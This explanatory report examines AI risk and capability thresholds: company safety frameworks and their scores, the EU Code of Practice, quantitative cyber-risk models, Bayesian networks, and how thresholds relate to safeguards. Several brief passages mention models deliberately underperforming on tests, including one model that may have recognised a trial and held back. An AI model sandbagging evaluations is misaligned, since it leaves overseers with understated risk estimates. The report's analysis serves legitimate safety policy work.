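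A few companies define their thresholds in terms closer to risk. In the thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected, Google DeepMind's cyber level refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines probability and severity, but the framework does not define "severe". One of Magic's conditions is that a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". This specifies the attacker, the budget and the harm, but leaves the probability vague. With "a 10% chance" instead, it would be most of a risk threshold for one scenario.

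### How the company frameworks scored

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, checked this systematically in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. The study covers the 12 companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Its researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention the criterion, and 50% meant moderate detail with important gaps. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it.

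Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

Within those low totals, companies did better at describing in words what they wanted to prevent than at setting a tolerance that combines severity with probability. Meta scored 75% on the first criterion because it names catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk, and eight of the 12 companies scored at least 25%. Scores were much lower on the second, and no company had set such a tolerance. Meta received 10%, which seems generous, for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks.

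Almost no company explained how it chose its risk tolerance or reported seeking outside advice or public input. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for its misalignment levels because it considered those levels exploratory.

These percentages depend on the benchmark. SaferAI took its criteria from a risk management scheme whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. It had also helped G42, one of the companies it graded, write its framework. Another team might have placed Meta below Google DeepMind, as other rankings do. The scores also measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may have stricter rules in private. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. But it takes little judgement to see that a framework contains no probability.

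The researchers say the gap matters because a company without an explicit tolerance still accepts some level of risk, implied by its choice of safeguards. Outsiders cannot see what that level is or tell when the company has raised it.

The companies' commitments to stop were also weak. Only four companies reached 50% for a policy of halting when they cannot achieve the necessary safeguards. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical level but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

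Some frameworks also contained an escape clause based on marginal risk. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. These clauses let risk accumulate because the baseline moves each time another developer releases a dangerous model, and they are looser than California's rule for published information.

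### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

A company that provides a general-purpose model in the European Union can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter, from July 2025, requires signatories to set "systemic risk acceptance criteria". These criteria are mostly capability thresholds, although their name suggests risk thresholds.

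For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The tiers may also include the model's propensities (what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do), estimates of risk or other metrics, but the Code does not require these. A signatory may use another kind of criterion instead only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of four that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

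Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin, and it must justify how its tiers ensure that they are. This is difficult without some idea of how much risk is acceptable, so a company needs a risk threshold in its reasoning even if it never publishes one.

When SaferAI graded AI companies, none showed that its combination of capability levels and safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, for explaining why particular capabilities call for particular levels of security.

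### What a complete threshold would still need

Researchers have urged companies and governments to go further. Raman and colleagues (2025) made recommendations on intolerable risk in eight areas, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption, and advised aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce. Jackson and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, cite that work for the point that a threshold needs to reflect a range of threat scenarios and their impacts, and that capability tests are not enough. They cite Caputo and colleagues' (2025) proposal on risk tiers, among others, as similar work. They also argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, "so that we know when we are approaching them".

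A complete risk threshold could start from California's definition. It might require that the probability of a developer's models materially contributing to an incident with more than 50 deaths stay below one in 10,000 a year, and bar a developer that cannot show this from releasing a new model. The figure is only an illustration. Writing such a threshold would also involve several decisions that the existing texts leave open. Serious injuries and property damage would need their own limits. The limit would have to cover all of a developer's models together, as ONR's limits cover a whole nuclear site, and a government concerned about the total risk from all developers would need to divide an allowance among them.

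Companies also have a reason not to volunteer a numerical risk threshold. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a promise to avoid "severe" harm is much harder to violate than a promise to keep the probability of harm below one in 10,000. Legislatures that want numerical thresholds will probably have to require them.

The threshold would also have to specify who estimates the probability and what counts as evidence, because years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the risk is below the limit. A developer whose true risk was one in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit in this example, would still have about a 95% chance of going 50 years without a catastrophe.

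## Can the risk from an AI model be estimated well enough?

Whether a risk estimate is accurate enough depends on how close it is to the limit. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can still show that the risk is below the limit if the estimate is a thousandth of the limit, but not if it is half. The best published estimates of AI's effect on cyberattacks could be wrong by about that factor. Researchers who tried to produce a figure for biological weapons decided that the evidence would not support one.

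### Building an estimate in six steps

The most developed method comes from SaferAI, the organisation that graded the company frameworks, and is set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists that paper among the few publications that now form the basis for modelling risks from AI. The method has six steps, which are meant to produce a claim that a regulator could compare with a threshold. Such a claim might be that, with 90% confidence, a model with a certain test score would cause over $1 billion in expected damage a year.

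The analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The team counted 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks alone, far too many to model. It dropped the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and kept those that were common in the past or that AI seemed likely to change most.

The second step is to write a risk model for each scenario, describing how a model's capabilities could lead to harm. For deliberate misuse, the calculation is:

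yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If an attack has several steps, its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps worked. If the attacker has several independent routes, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that they all fail.

Third, the analyst uses crime statistics and past cases to estimate the baseline, meaning the harm without AI, and asks an outside expert to review the estimate. The team tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three.

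In the fourth step, the team chooses indicators of what an AI model can do. It uses benchmark scores because uplift studies and red-teaming are expensive and go out of date quickly, and there are too few reports of real incidents.

Fifth, experts estimate how AI would change the baseline. The team shows them a benchmark task and asks them to imagine a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given step of the attack. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links benchmark scores to probabilities. For each estimate, they give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and revise them individually.

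In the last step, a computer picks a value for each input from one expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times with different values and experts. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible results.

The table shows the central calculation with invented numbers.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
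| Chance of success | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $45 million |

No input rises by more than half, but the expected harm more than doubles. The marginal risk is $25 million a year. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the experts estimated all four inputs at half their true values, the result would be one-sixteenth of the true figure.

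It is also hard to know how finely to divide an attack into steps. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a benchmark, but a list of narrow steps leaves out any route that nobody thought of. An expert who answers a broad question may allow for such routes without naming them.

### What human and simulated experts estimated

The same group then applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because even that could require about 50 estimates from each person, in two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an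 AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in autumn 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm fell. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the method. Some baseline ranges had a long tail of high values, which raised their average, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more even ranges.

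The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario that the humans had assessed. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

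This does not show that the humans were right, since one of them apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. But eight of the nine results rely only on simulated experts. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that other experts can identify where they disagree.

One of the study's two benchmarks, a set of 40 hacking puzzles called Cybench, has already become too easy for the best models. When the team ran its simulations, the best models solved a little over half of the puzzles. By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* had ruled Cybench out as an indicator because the best score had reached about 93%. Once models can solve the hardest task, the method gives the same risk estimate for a model that barely solves it as for one that is far more capable.

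Some of the method's errors push its estimates in a known direction, either too low or too high. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so they probably give too little weight to a rare attack that is far worse than average. The estimates also assume that tests reveal everything a model can do. If testers fail to bring out its full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, the estimates for every scenario will be too low. Murray and colleagues think this possibility would outweigh every other input if they included it. However, they also left out improvements that defenders might make in response, which makes the estimates too high.

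Real events could at least show whether some of the estimates are badly wrong. One of the team's models predicts that once AI can solve the other benchmark, each criminal group will launch substantially more of one kind of ransomware attack, enough for security companies to notice. But a rise in crime would be hard to attribute to one level of AI capability, because AI models keep improving while researchers collect the data. The team also hopes to publish predictions before researchers run uplift studies.

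### Bayesian networks

Multiplying the chances of separate steps gives the wrong answer when success at each step depends on the same factor, such as the attacker's skill. If half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed at each 10% of the time, the average success rate for each step is 50%. Multiplying those averages gives 25% for the whole attack. The correct figure is 41%, because most attackers who complete the first step are skilled and will probably complete the second.

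A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents a variable, with a probability for each of its possible states, and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, propose using these networks for AI risk thresholds, with phishing as their case study. A network can include the attacker's skill as a separate variable.

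A network's main attraction is that analysts can update it with new evidence. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. If it does, its messages will fool 4% of recipients; if not, they will fool 1%. The expected share of recipients fooled is therefore 1.9%. They then give the model a test that expert-level models pass 90% of the time and others pass 20% of the time. If it passes, the probability that it is at expert level rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%, and the expected share fooled rises to about 3%.

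The network can also combine opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations. If an expert estimates a 10% chance of success and the analysts give this the weight of 50 cases, it counts as five successes in 50. If researchers then record 15 successes in 50 real cases, the combined estimate is 20 in 100, or 20%. The expert's estimate matters less as more data arrive.

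Jackson and colleagues object that company thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs, so a model just below the cut-off counts as safe. A network could show how close a model is to a threshold and how several modest abilities combine. But someone would still have to decide how probable a harm must be before the company acts.

Networks also require many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five others needs 32, one for each combination, and most would have to come from experts. The Berkeley researchers expect the first networks to be fairly small and to cover only a few critical thresholds. SaferAI's cyber models already use a simplified form, in which each step depends only on the previous one and on the benchmark score. These models make no allowance for routes to success that nobody modelled, which biases the results downwards.

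### From $500 billion to 1.5%

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes a calculation of this kind all the way to a limit on how widely a company may release a model. The formula is:

added harm = s × Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. Σ adds up the results for every type of attack. The multiplier s depends on how openly the company releases the model. It is 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers, 2 if the company publishes the weights, and almost 0 if only employees have access.

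The baseline is $500 billion a year in worldwide damage from cybercrime, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It comes from a separate study that combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on security spending. The researchers treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a minimum.

The researchers divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. The most common type has 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed, each causing $10,000 of harm, for a total of $80 billion. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add 16 million attempts, of which 12% would succeed, for another $19.2 billion of harm. Across all ten types, public access to such a model would add $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, exposure would have to fall to about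 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level with public access.

This percentage is much less certain than it looks. It would be about 7% with a baseline of $100 billion and about 0.7% with a baseline of $1 trillion. The researchers mostly chose the inputs below the baseline themselves, including the attempts, the damage and the release multipliers. They describe these as illustrative assumptions, to be replaced with expert estimates and audited data. They also set the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion.

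The conclusions about release depend heavily on the multipliers, and no cited source supports any of them. According to the calculation, a company that gave access only to vetted users would add $0.32 billion of harm a year, which is below the limit. If the true multipliers were just over three times higher, the harm would exceed the limit.

The paper has two conflicting estimates of an important input, the model's success rate in serious intrusions. A test on a simulated company network suggests 60%, but multiplying step-by-step probabilities from Murray and colleagues gives 8.4%. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, because nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from common, low-skill crime. Even if the model never completed a serious intrusion, the total would be about $49.9 billion. The headline figure therefore depends very little on the advanced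 hacking skills that company thresholds mainly cover.

The comparison with $1 billion is also inexact. California's definition of a catastrophe applies that figure to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of losses between $10,000 and $550,000. The researchers acknowledge this and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

A fairer comparison would be based on how often AI would cause a single incident costing more than $1 billion. In the paper's inputs, only two of the ten types of attack cause average damage above $1 billion, and AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year across the two. That suggests roughly one every 380 years, which might still be too many but is very different from exceeding a limit 68 times over. The same inputs imply about seven attacks a year on this scale without AI. Someone could check that figure against the historical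 record before relying on the others.

The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. If defenders' use of AI offset three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill crime, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

### A trigger that fires after one success

The same paper proposes a trigger for cyber risk that uses the simulated network, where a model must complete a 32-step attack, rather than the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once the lower confidence bound on the model's success rate was above zero. This bound is roughly the lowest true rate reasonably consistent with the results.

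One lucky result can still decide the matter, even though the researchers chose a confidence bound to prevent this. A model that succeeds once cannot have a true success rate of zero, so one success puts the lower bound above zero, however many times the model fails. With one success in ten trials, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.25%.

The number of trials therefore determines how strict the trigger is. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of setting it off in ten trials and a 63% chance in 100. The researchers would fix the number of trials and the model's computing budget in advance. This prevents a company from choosing them to suit itself, but it does not justify any particular number.

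Requiring the bound to be above 5% would solve the problem of the lucky result. A model would then need three successes in ten trials to set off the trigger. Claude Mythos Preview, with six, would set it off, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with two, would not. The researchers preferred zero because they would have to defend any other value, and because no model before 2026 had completed the whole attack. That is a reasonable basis for a capability threshold, but the researchers did not use the estimate of harm to set it.

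### Why the biological evidence did not support a number

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same formula to biological weapons, with harm measured in casualties, but leaves the inputs blank. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to give a usable rate of attempts. Nobody has observed how often such an attack succeeds from start to finish, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Next year's crime figures might correct a bad estimate of cyber risk, but no equivalent data exist for biological attacks.

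Experts can still estimate probabilities for events that have never happened, and some have. A 2024 study by RAND, a research organisation, compared teams that had an AI model with teams that had only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their attack plans were. But the study scored whole plans and did not estimate the chance of each stage. The researchers found no published exercise that covers every stage separately, starts from an explicit baseline, and has been accepted across companies.

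Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, while the main obstacles are still materials and practical skill. For example, a group with a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a 1% chance of carrying it out would have a 0.5% chance of succeeding overall. An AI model that guaranteed a workable plan would raise this to only 1%, and so would one that doubled the chance of carrying out the plan. A high score on a knowledge test is therefore weak evidence about the overall risk.

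The practical obstacles offer less protection than this example suggests. A group with several ways to get past an obstacle is more likely to succeed than a group with only one, and AI design tools and automated laboratories are making some obstacles easier to overcome.

Anthropic's trials comparing people with and without AI help come closest to testing the whole process. One model multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and a later one by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance. The later model may also have recognised that it was in a trial and held back.

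The researchers would want the trigger to fire if, in at least a tenth of simulations based on expert estimates, AI multiplied the chance of a successful attack by a preset factor, such as two. Most of the increase would have to come from the practical stages. Nobody has yet produced the estimates for those stages, although a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the EU AI Act.

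Leaving out a biological figure was the right decision, because one produced the same way as the cyber figure would have looked just as precise but had even less evidence behind it.

### Three objections to relying on estimates

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points.

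They reply that an estimate can inform a decision without determining it. If the estimated risk is above the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the estimate alone would not block a release. This seems right as long as two sets of experts can produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten. It also means that, for now, a risk threshold offers much less protection than its precise wording suggests.

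The second objection is that rare disasters leave no record, so even decades without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. Other industries avoid this problem by studying the more common failures that could combine to cause a disaster. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm from AI for the same reason. This would help most with cyberattacks, because many of the individual steps in an attack happen every day. Developers would have to share their data, because often only they know that their monitoring has stopped an attack. But the approach cannot cover a kind of disaster that nobody has imagined, and Murray and colleagues accept that entirely new threats would need a different method.

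The third objection is that a company has an incentive to produce a low estimate if a high one could delay its product. It could do so without obvious falsification. If a risk model multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, reducing each probability by a fifth makes the final estimate about nine times lower, and each reduction could look like a reasonable judgement.

Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, so that nobody can adjust an answer to reach a desired total. But Murray and colleagues kept the same experts throughout a scenario because they thought estimating some inputs helps with others, and splitting up the work would lose that benefit. The company would also still choose the scenarios and combine the answers, and could influence the result at either point.

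Another remedy is to use outside assessors from varied backgrounds. They have less to gain from a low risk estimate, but a company that selects and pays them can choose optimists. Few people are available, because the work requires knowledge of both AI and the particular danger, and one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

Regulators could instead check the company's estimate or make their own. To check it, they could require the company to explain its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Koessler and colleagues warn that checking estimates case by case would take a lot of effort and expertise. Still, a separate estimate is the strongest of the three remedies, because the company controls neither the scenarios nor the final calculation. To make one, the regulator would need the company's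 test results and the government's intelligence about attackers. If the two estimates differed by a factor of ten, the regulator could compare their inputs and ask the company to justify the ones that caused the difference.

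## What is a capability threshold, and are mitigations part of it?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model could cause severe harm unless its developer takes further precautions. One example is the ability to guide someone with no training in biology through making a biological weapon. Companies use these thresholds more than any other kind, largely because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how much harm it will cause.

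People disagree about whether the definition of a capability threshold includes mitigations. Some define the threshold as the capability alone and treat mitigations as the company's response to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes this approach, defining capability thresholds as capabilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares company frameworks, likewise describes capability levels that would "require new robust mitigations".

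On the paired reading, a capability threshold includes both a capability and adequate mitigations, so a model crosses it only if it has the capability without those mitigations. Schuett and colleagues gave this definition to the experts in their survey and put the capability-only reading in a footnote. They cite Koessler and colleagues for the paired definition, but Koessler and colleagues define capability thresholds as capabilities that make additional safety measures necessary, which is closer to the capability-only reading.

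### One model under both readings

Suppose a company tests a new model with its safeguards switched off and finds that it would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. The company then trains the model to refuse requests for such help and adds filters and monitoring. Its testers can no longer get the help, and the company judges the safeguards adequate.

Suppose also that the company follows the rules the surveyed experts supported. They favoured telling the board (1.20), an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04) when a model exceeds a capability threshold, and pausing if the company cannot put adequate mitigations in place (0.83). The scores are on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

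| Question | Capability-only reading | Paired reading |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed the threshold? | Yes | No, because its safeguards are adequate |
| Whom must the company tell? | The board, an independent public body and the government | Nobody |
| Must work pause? | No, because the company found adequate safeguards | No |
| What if someone later defeats the safeguards? | The threshold remains crossed, and work must pause if the company cannot repair them | The model now crosses the threshold, so the company must tell others, and pause if it cannot repair them |

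Both readings allow the company to release the model, but they differ in what other people learn and when. On the paired reading, whether the company has anything to report depends on its opinion of its own safeguards, and the government might first hear of the dangerous ability after those safeguards fail.

The readings also differ on when a pause would end. Under the survey statement, a company without adequate mitigations should pause "until the thresholds are no longer exceeded". On the paired reading, the pause ends when the safeguards are good enough. On the capability-only reading, taken literally, it ends only if the company removes the ability from the model, perhaps along with much of the model's usefulness to biologists. The experts probably had the paired reading in mind, since it was the one they were shown.

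The capability-only reading also has a drawback. Once every leading model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is little help in telling which of them are dangerous, because a heavily guarded model and an unguarded one get the same label. The paired reading distinguishes them, and it is closer to what people want to know before a release.

A company can define its thresholds on one reading and attach duties to them on the other. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whether a model reaches a "critical capability level" depends only on its abilities. But the company aims to inform governments only if the model then poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Under that rule, the company in the example would have nothing to tell the government, just as on the paired reading. It would be better to report based on capability and decide on release after considering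 the safeguards.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

The table paraphrases some companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, which show how much the wording varies. Google DeepMind's and Meta's come from the frameworks they published in April 2026, OpenAI's from its 2025 framework, and Magic's from its 2024 policy.

| Company and level | What would cross the threshold | What an evaluator has to judge |
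|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes obstacles to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, Critical | With no human help, the model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and writes working attacks; or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | What the model can do |
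| Magic | Among other conditions, the model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold | How much it helps a particular kind of person |
| Meta | The model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in a catastrophe | How much it helps bring about a particular event |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm would follow |

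OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the framework's two capability levels in general terms. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while one with Critical capability could open new ones. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated the Critical wording almost unchanged in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

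OpenAI requires different safeguards for the same capability level in different areas. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology or chemistry requires security controls and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, it probably also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when staff use it on a large scale. For a model that speeds up AI research, it requires only security controls. The 2025 framework described Critical capability, the most dangerous level, in some detail but did not yet specify the response to it.

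Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets each critical level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. But its wording also covers much more than capabilities. Deciding whether a model adds "expected harm" compared with a world without generative AI requires considering how many attackers would use it, what they would attack and how well the targets would withstand the attacks.

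*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that one model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's critical level. A model that can break into an ordinary company network unaided would meet OpenAI's description as soon as testers confirmed the ability. But if defenders have the same model and patch their systems first, it may add little expected harm, and Google DeepMind could reasonably say that it remains below the critical level. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to compare after it dropped the category from its framework in February 2026.

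Meta begins with a catastrophic outcome and works backwards. In the version that Jackson and colleagues examined, one outcome was the automated takeover of a company network protected by current best practice. Meta described an attack that would produce this outcome and the ability the attack would require, which was reliably solving complex hacking exercises at a professional level. Tests can measure that ability, but the threshold depends on the whole scenario.

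Meta has also changed how much a model must contribute to a scenario. The test in its earlier *Frontier AI Framework* was whether a model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this with "substantially contribute". The new test is probably stricter, because a model that only matched a rival's could contribute substantially without uniquely enabling anything, since attackers could have used the rival's model instead.

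A developer could test for Magic's tenfold reduction by timing experts with and without the model. The test would show how much the model helps, but the danger also depends on how many people want to carry out the attack. A threefold reduction could matter much more when thousands of people want to carry out an attack than a tenfold reduction when nobody does.

OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important hacking tasks, but a later version dropped the figure. Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

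### How capability thresholds blur into risk thresholds

The thresholds in the table range from almost pure capability to something close to risk. The difference shows if we imagine a world with no attackers. A model could still reach OpenAI's Critical level there, because it could still find the flaws and write the attacks, but it could not reach Google DeepMind's cyber level, because there would be nobody to cause additional harm.

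Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level is not a complete risk threshold, because it doesn't specify a probability of harm or a time period. In practice, evaluators test capabilities and judge whether severe harm would follow, so the level combines a measurable capability with an unstated estimate of risk.

Another of the company's levels, the "acceleration" level for AI research, concerns a model's effect on progress rather than its capability in the ordinary sense. A model reaches this level if it has been used to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. An evaluator can confirm this only after it has happened, whereas most capability thresholds are meant to give a warning beforehand.

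The labels add to the confusion, since OpenAI's 2023 framework and Meta's both call such levels "risk thresholds". Koessler and colleagues suggest that OpenAI chose the phrase because it intended the levels to keep risk acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum avoids the problem by calling Meta's approach "outcome-based" and treating it as a link between capability and risk thresholds.

### The Frontier Model Forum's two steps

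The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) offers a way to resolve the dispute over mitigations by splitting the decision into two steps, each with its own threshold.

An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without more safeguards. If a model crosses it, the company assesses the model more closely and may strengthen baseline protection. The company then uses an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether it may train the model further or release it with the safeguards in place. This decision depends on the model's abilities, how well the safeguards are likely to work, and how well society could cope.

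The biology model in the example above would cross the enabling threshold, and everyone entitled to a warning could get one. If its safeguards held up, it would still meet the standard for release. Each reading of "capability threshold" therefore describes a different step. This arrangement also lets a company avoid paying for elaborate safeguards years too early, while knowing in advance what will make them necessary.

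Most of the Forum's members already worked in roughly this way, though their standards for the second step were loose. OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Amazon asked whether they appropriately reduce it, for instance by stopping malicious users from reliably drawing out the capability. Anthropic required a separate assessment of its safeguards. The second step therefore serves the purpose of a risk threshold, but none of these standards sets a numerical limit on risk.

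Meta's system fits less neatly. The Forum places Meta's moderate, high and critical tiers in the second step, but under the 2026 framework, Meta usually assigns the tier by testing a version of the model without safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk separately. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company tests models before and after applying protections.

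Splitting the decision also lets a company use a different baseline at each step. Anthropic's 2025 framework compared a model's abilities with the resources available in 2023, a fixed baseline, but its escape clause let the company take rivals' weaker protection into account when choosing safeguards. Under its current framework, Google DeepMind similarly measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, but it considers what rival models can do and how well their developers protect them when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

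A fixed baseline is therefore a limited safeguard. It ensures that the company notices a dangerous ability, but the company can still release the model on the grounds that a rival's is just as dangerous. The Forum calls the gradual build-up of risk that moving baselines allow "risk creep", but it warns that a baseline fixed forever could handicap careful companies and would ignore changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI. It suggests, as one approach, that developers keep their standards at least as strict as the rest of the industry's and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible.

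### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk model

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies derive capability thresholds from a risk threshold, which is more systematic than asking experts which abilities sound alarming. A company first sets the risk threshold, then uses a risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed it. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company can use the same model to identify which safeguards would bring the risk back under the risk threshold.

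In an invented example, a company decides that its model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 100 or more people. Analysts estimate that a group makes a serious attempt once every five years, or 0.2 attempts a year. They also estimate how much three levels of model ability would raise a group's chance of success.

| What the model can do | Added chance of success per attempt | Added yearly risk | Share of the added risk that safeguards must remove |
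|---|---|---|---|
| Explain published methods | 0.01 percentage points | 1 in 50,000 | None |
| Work out why an experiment failed | 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 5,000 | Half |
| Plan and direct the whole project | 1 percentage point | 1 in 500 | 95% |

The limit falls between the top two rows, so the company would set its threshold at the ability to work out why an experiment failed. If safeguards stopped three-quarters of dangerous uses, the added risk at that level would be one in 20,000, and the company could go ahead. The same safeguards would be far too weak for a model that could direct the whole project. The calculation therefore gives both a level of ability and the strength of mitigation it requires, as the paired reading assumes.

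A company that ignored likelihood and asked only whether its model could contribute to an attack would have to set the threshold at explaining published methods, although the estimated risk there is only a fifth of the limit. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies mostly reasoned this way. They warned that doing so can make thresholds too strict, because dangerous people may have no access to the model, or society may strengthen its defences. At least one company, Anthropic, planned to take likelihood into account.

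The harm from an overly strict threshold depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If crossing it only leads to more tests, as in the Forum's first step, the developer loses some staff time. If it blocks a release, doctors and researchers could lose a useful tool for little gain in safety. Google DeepMind's method of finding the smallest dangerous set of capabilities therefore makes sense, because the company largely ignores likelihood when setting the trigger but considers it before deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

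Ignoring likelihood can also make a threshold too loose. A company that looks only for abilities that could cause a disaster on their own may set its threshold at the ability to shut down a power grid, and ignore a model that makes 100,000 ordinary fraudsters slightly more successful. Jackson and colleagues make the related criticism that company thresholds focus on novel attacks and may miss gradual improvements in common ones.

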